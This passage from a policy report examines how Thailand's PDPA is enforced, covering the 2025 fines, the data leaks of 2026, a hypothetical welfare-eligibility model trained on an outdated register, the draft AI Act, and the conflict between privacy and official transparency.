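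On 1 August 2025 the PDPC announced eight more fines in five cases, which Tilleke & Gibbins' *More Than a Warning* (2025) describes. Six of the eight fell on private businesses and contractors in four cases:

| Who paid | What went wrong | Fine (baht) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer retailer | A leak led to phone scams, and over 100 people complained | 7,000,000 |
| Toy company's data processor | An intruder altered about 200,000 records, and the processor did not tell the company | 3,000,000 |
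| Cosmetics company | Customer data reached scammers, and the company did not notify the PDPC | 2,500,000 |
| Private hospital | Over 1,000 patient records meant for destruction became wrappers for sweets | 1,210,000 |
| Toy company | The same intrusion, though the company promptly helped its customers | 500,000 |
| Hospital's contractor | Kept the patient records and did not report the leak | 16,940 |

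The computer retailer's fine appears to be separate from J.I.B.'s, although it looks like the same fine counted twice. The eight fines of 2025 add up to 14.53 million baht. MLex's *Thai privacy regulator steps up enforcement with fines in five cases* (2025) gives the official total since the law took effect as nine orders and more than 21.5 million baht, which can be reached only by adding J.I.B.'s 7 million to the 2025 fines.

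The Act's maximum fines for poor security, an unreported breach and a missing data protection officer also add up to seven million. Tilleke & Gibbins list those three failings for the 2025 retailer, so the PDPC seems to have imposed the maximum fine for each.

### The state agency

In the remaining 2025 case, hackers attacked a state agency's web app, and the data of 200,000 people ended up for sale on the dark web. The agency had weak passwords, had not assessed the risks and had no data processing agreement with the app's developer. The developer had not applied privacy by design, which was one of Sarinee's three criteria for Thai Chana. The PDPC fined the agency and the developer 153,120 baht each.

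The agency's fine comes to less than one baht per person affected. The toy company had about as many records and an intrusion that lasted ten minutes, but it paid more than three times as much. The PDPC considered revenue and size when it fined the computer retailer, and a state agency has no revenue in the ordinary sense, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the "same standard" for state and private bodies that the PDPC described in a June 2026 statement published by the Thai news site RYT9.

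Even a much larger fine might have changed little, since an agency pays with public money. But the PDPC did fine a state agency, which is surprising given Nakorn's account of the committee.

### The leaks of 2026

The June 2026 statement puts total fines at over 21.5 million baht, the same figure as in August 2025. Unless the PDPC reused an old number, it had issued no significant fine in almost eleven months. The PDPC had checked or advised more than 590,000 organisations and was aiming for zero data leaks.

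Leaks were getting worse. In June the head of a software company, who monitors groups that trade personal data, reported a leak covering 36.1 million people, more than half the population. Officials could not tell which agency the data came from, according to the Thai news site Post Today. The ministry told the PDPC to investigate and warned that trading in personal data could bring five years in prison. The maximum prison term under the PDPA is one year, so the ministry must have been referring to another law.

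RYT9 reported that in late July the PDPC was demanding more evidence about two other leaks, one involving health data linked to the Mor Prom system and the other involving about 200,000 users of an investor website. RYT9 also reported that days later, ID photographs of citizens, ministers and the prime minister were circulating online.

The government said nobody had hacked its systems. Someone had used leaked passwords to look up more than 800 people, according to Post Today. Four days later the digital economy minister spoke of more than 200 million leaked users, Post Today reported. That is about three times Thailand's population, so he was presumably counting accounts. He ordered checks of 30,000 state systems in 15 days. At 2,000 a day, the checks were unlikely to be thorough.

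That same summer, legislators were considering a bill to add the prevention of corruption to the security exemption in section 4, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, and public consultation ran until 15 August 2026. Telling a suspect what data investigators hold could ruin an inquiry, but an exemption from notice and access requests would prevent that without removing the limits on what investigators collect.

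Companies may be getting better at reporting data breaches. In November, Amadeus, a supplier to Thai Airways, told the airline that an outsider had accessed the bookings of 65,029 passengers. The airline blocked the access and reported the breach to the PDPC, according to Post Today. Several of the companies fined in 2025 had failed to report their breaches.

### Still on paper?

The PDPA is now clearly being enforced against companies that leak data, but it is still mostly unenforced against the state, which has received one small fine in a year of very large leaks.

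The PDPC also tends to punish different violations from the ones people complain about. By January 2026 it had recorded 2,672 complaints, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Takeaways from Thailand's Data Privacy Day 2026* (2026). The most common complaints were that organisations collected more data than they needed, or collected, used or disclosed data without a legal ground. The fines were mostly for weak security, unreported breaches, and missing data protection officers or paperwork.

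One likely reason is that leaks are easier to find. Victims notice when scammers start calling, and the PDPC has a crawler that constantly monitors the web for breaches. A second use of data inside an organisation leaves much less evidence. The PDPC knows that this happens, since its examples of violations in January included hospitals that used patients' treatment data to send them birthday cards. None of the eight fines in 2025 was for anything like that, although Sarinee had warned about possible undeclared purposes in Thai Chana.

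## Data governance as a basis for AI

Sarinee's documented statements on personal data are about its collection. Prachatai's collected coverage of her, which includes stories on the digital bills of 2015 and on her lawsuits, doesn't mention AI, although her Thai columns may discuss it. The argument below is this report's own extension of her three questions about Thai Chana to AI.

### From data to decisions

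Sarinee argues that the rules for data have to work before anyone uses AI on people, because AI systems depend on data. If an organisation collects data without a clear purpose, consent or a way to correct mistakes, those faults carry over into the decisions AI makes.

Hardly anyone disputes that data governance is a basis for AI. CIGI's *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* (2024) opens with this point and criticizes policymakers for still treating data governance and AI governance as separate subjects. But an agency may buy a model that a foreign company trained on data the agency has never seen. In that case, good rules for the agency's own records improve the data it enters into the model but not the data the model was trained on.

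The second step is only partly right, because the three faults do different kinds of damage. Without correction, errors stay in the data. An unclear or changed purpose also causes errors, because a record made for one purpose often measures the wrong thing for another. A house registration, for example, shows where a person is registered, which may not be where she lives. Lack of consent may make a decision illegitimate, but it does not make the data less accurate. Asking for consent can even make a dataset less representative if the people who refuse differ from those who agree.

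Accurate data can also lead to unfair decisions. In 2020 the UK cancelled its A-level exams, which largely decide university admission, and used an algorithm to calculate grades. Mozilla's *The AI problem we can't ignore* describes how the algorithm relied on historical data that reflected the greater resources of private schools, and so marked down state school students disproportionately. Correcting individual records would not have helped much, because the past results were presumably real and the fault lay in using a school's history to judge a student.

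The conclusion that data rules must come before AI is used on people is too strong as a general rule, but it is about right for decisions that people cannot easily challenge. Officials already make decisions from bad records, and a model that uses the same records might do no worse. It might even do better if someone trained it to flag entries that look out of date. But a model has only the record, so it cannot notice, as a clerk can, that the applicant at the desk plainly isn't earning the salary on the screen.

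### A welfare model and an old register

Suppose a Thai ministry wants to decide who qualifies for a cash benefit. It trains a model on a register of households' jobs, land, vehicles and income to estimate what each applicant earns, and automatically rejects anyone whose estimated income is over the limit.

Of 10,000 applicants, 4,000 are poor enough to qualify. But the register still shows jobs that 400 of them have lost. The model rejects all 400 and classifies everyone else correctly, so its accuracy is 96%.

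That figure hides who bears the errors. Say 1,000 of the 4,000 are seasonal workers, who change jobs often, and 300 of the outdated entries are theirs:

| Qualifying applicants | Number | Wrongly refused | Share refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seasonal workers | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 3,000 | 100 | 3.3% |

The ministry would probably not discover this by testing the model. The obvious test is to compare the model's decisions with the incomes in the register, which wrongly show that the 400 earn too much, so the model would appear to make no mistakes. To find the errors, the ministry would have to visit a sample of applicants and ask what they earn now.

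Missing entries do a different kind of harm. If an applicant's income is blank, the developer has to choose how the model handles it. A common method is to fill in the average income. If that average is above the income limit, a poor applicant will look too rich to qualify. Households missing from the register altogether have no entry to correct, and the model learns nothing from them.

Sarinee's question about whether data is fit for purpose would reveal most of these problems, because the ministry would have to check whether the register measures present income. Privacy by design is harder to apply, since it favours giving the model as few details as possible, but the ministry cannot compare refusal rates for seasonal workers without knowing which applicants they are. Comparing rates by ethnicity or disability is harder still, because the PDPA treats both as sensitive. If the law permits,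 it may be best to keep such details out of the model and let a separate team use them only for testing.

### What the PDPA gives the applicant

Under the PDPA, a seasonal worker whom the model wrongly refuses can ask for a copy of her data and find the old job in it. Section 35 requires the ministry to keep personal data accurate, up to date, complete and not misleading, and she can ask it to correct the entry. If the ministry declines, it must record her request and its reasons.

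Purpose limitation may help too. If the ministry built the register to pay an earlier benefit, using it to train a model is arguably a new purpose. But a ministry that had announced its purpose as "administering welfare" could reply that the purpose had not changed. Her consent probably matters little, because the ministry could rely on its public task instead.

The duty of accuracy in section 35 is the most relevant rule here, but it is weakly enforced. The Act's list of administrative fines does not seem to cover breaches of it, although she could claim compensation for any damage. Correcting the entry changes only her own record. The Act does not clearly require the ministry to retrain a model that learned from the old entry, or to look for the other 299 seasonal workers in the same position.

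Several problems fall outside the Act altogether:

- *Bias.* A model can treat one group worse than another while using accurate data that the ministry collected lawfully.
- *Errors in other data.* If the ministry set the income limit from an outdated table of provincial living costs, every applicant in a province could suffer, but the table is not personal data.
- *Contesting the decision.* The PDPA has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means and, where it allows them, usually lets people demand human review.

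The PDPA's right to object is a poor substitute for that last right. An applicant who stops the ministry from using her data is unlikely to get the benefit. She might be able to appeal under Thailand's general law on administrative decisions, but that law would not help a customer denied a loan because of a private bank's model.

### The regulator's position and the draft AI Act

On 9 July 2026 the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which had defended the PDPA's state exemptions in 2019, released a draft AI Act for public comment. Less than two weeks later the PDPC's chairman, Thienchai, urged organisations not to wait for the Act. He said the PDPA already provides an enforceable framework for AI systems that process personal data (Galvez, 2026, *Thailand urges businesses to use privacy law to strengthen AI governance*). He also said the PDPC was preparing guidance on AI practice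 for release later in the year.

This is sensible advice on timing. The PDPA took three years from publication to full enforcement, and an AI law could take as long. A company that trains a model on its customers' records already needs a legal ground and a stated purpose, and must secure the data.

It claims too much as a description of the law. The PDPC has mostly issued fines for leaks and missing paperwork, and a model can be unfair without leaking data. Guidance could encourage organisations to test for bias or let people ask for a human decision, but it probably could not create a right that the Act lacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, Solove (2025) takes a position between the two camps, arguing that existing privacy law falls far short of solving AI's privacy problems but that a properly designed privacy law would go a long way towards solving them.

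Thailand's plans for a separate AI law have changed considerably. An earlier set of draft principles, summarised by Tilleke & Gibbins, might have given people rights to know when an organisation uses AI, to have its decisions explained and to contest them, though perhaps only where the risk was high. ETDA's AI Governance Centre would have overseen the system, with no new regulator, and the existing regulators in each sector would have decided which uses to prohibit or treat as high-risk. The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* reports that feedback from 80 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, was broadly supportive. But there were doubts about whether the sector regulators were ready to supervise AI.

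The 2026 draft centralises more power. According to Tech for Good Institute's *Governance Meets Reality*, the draft would create a National AI Committee with legal powers, restrict discriminatory profiling and covert manipulation, and require ethical impact assessments and a public registry for government AI systems. Baker McKenzie's *Thailand draft AI Act seven key implications* (2026) adds that the draft covers developers, providers, deployers and platform operators, including those abroad, and makes them strictly and jointly liable. Authorities could suspend a service or order a recall.

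The ban on discriminatory profiling and the impact assessment would matter most to the welfare applicant. An assessor who checked the register against real households might find the 400 errors before the ministry refused anyone. Strict liability would also mean the applicant didn't have to prove that someone had been careless, which would be difficult if the ministry blamed the developer and the developer blamed the register.

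According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the draft would also let the committee set terms in government contracts for AI services, including on data processing, security and what happens when the contract ends. That would address a known weakness, since the state agency that the PDPC fined in 2025 had no data processing agreement with its developer.

Another measure may arrive sooner. GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies* reports that ETDA has proposed turning its voluntary AI governance guideline into what its chief executive, Chaichana Mitrpant, called "a mandatory framework for all state agencies using AI". A mandatory framework could improve how agencies buy and test models, but it is less clear that a refused applicant could enforce it.

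On balance, the case for new legislation is stronger than the case for relying on the PDPA, but some of that legislation could be an amendment to the PDPA. A right to contest automated decisions belongs in the PDPA because the harm is the same whether or not the software counts as AI, and a spreadsheet with a fixed cut-off could refuse the same 400 people. The registry, the impact assessments and the rules on developers fit better in an AI law. Neither law would help her much if the government exempted its own agencies, and Nakorn's objection that the PDPC lacks independence could also apply to the AI regulator.

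### Privacy as a reason for secrecy

Sarinee's third question is about transparency and accountability, which require organisations to be open about themselves. For Thai government agencies, the main law on this is the Official Information Act of 1997, which gives people a right to information the agencies hold. Some agencies have become less willing to comply with the Act because of the PDPA.

Pitaksantayothin (2026), in *Fix Thailand's data confusion*, writes that agencies are unsure whether overlapping laws allow them to disclose information or require them to keep it secret. LIRNEasia's summary of the article, *Balancing privacy and transparency* (2026), says that some agencies now treat information traditionally considered public as personal data and withhold it.

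Their caution has some basis, because the PDPA's definition of personal data covers the names of an official who approved a contract and of the contractor's director. Section 3 generally applies the PDPA's rules on disclosure in addition to those in other laws. The incentives probably matter as much as the law's wording, because an agency risks a complaint and a fine if it discloses too much, but usually only an appeal if it discloses too little.

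But the two laws conflict less than this suggests. The PDPA lets an organisation use ordinary personal data without consent when it needs to comply with a law, such as the Official Information Act. Much of what an agency might withhold is not personal data. In the welfare case, the ministry should not publish a list of applicants and their incomes, but it could publish the model's error rates, the rules for blank entries, the age of the register and the share of applicants refused in each province. To avoid identifying anyone, it would have to combine groups so small that readers could guess who was in them.

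The applicant can see from her own file that one entry is wrong, but only figures for the whole group would show that the model rejects 30% of seasonal workers who qualify. The PDPA gives her no right to those figures. Data governance that covers only data protection therefore leaves out the evidence people need to check an AI system.

LIRNEasia's *The Forum on Data Governance in Thailand* (2025) distinguishes two ways of providing such evidence. The right to information mostly works by request and yields small amounts of specific material, though sections 7 and 9 of the Official Information Act require agencies to disclose some things without a request. Open data means publishing large, general datasets in advance. According to the forum's slides, a country needs both. A journalist could find a suspicious refusal rate in open data and then request the contract or the test results.

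A proposed amendment to section 24 of the PDPA would remove one excuse for withholding government information. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the public-task ground would expressly include disclosures the government must make under the Official Information Act or other laws. Officials could then release a contractor's name with less fear of breaking the PDPA.

The amendment would not stop agencies from citing other grounds. Pitaksantayothin also blames broad secrecy provisions outside the PDPA. He wants the PDPC and the Digital Government Development Agency, which ran Mor Chana's data processing, to work together to harmonise the laws. A joint list of records that agencies must always publish would be a practical start, and could include the test results of any model used to decide who receives public money.
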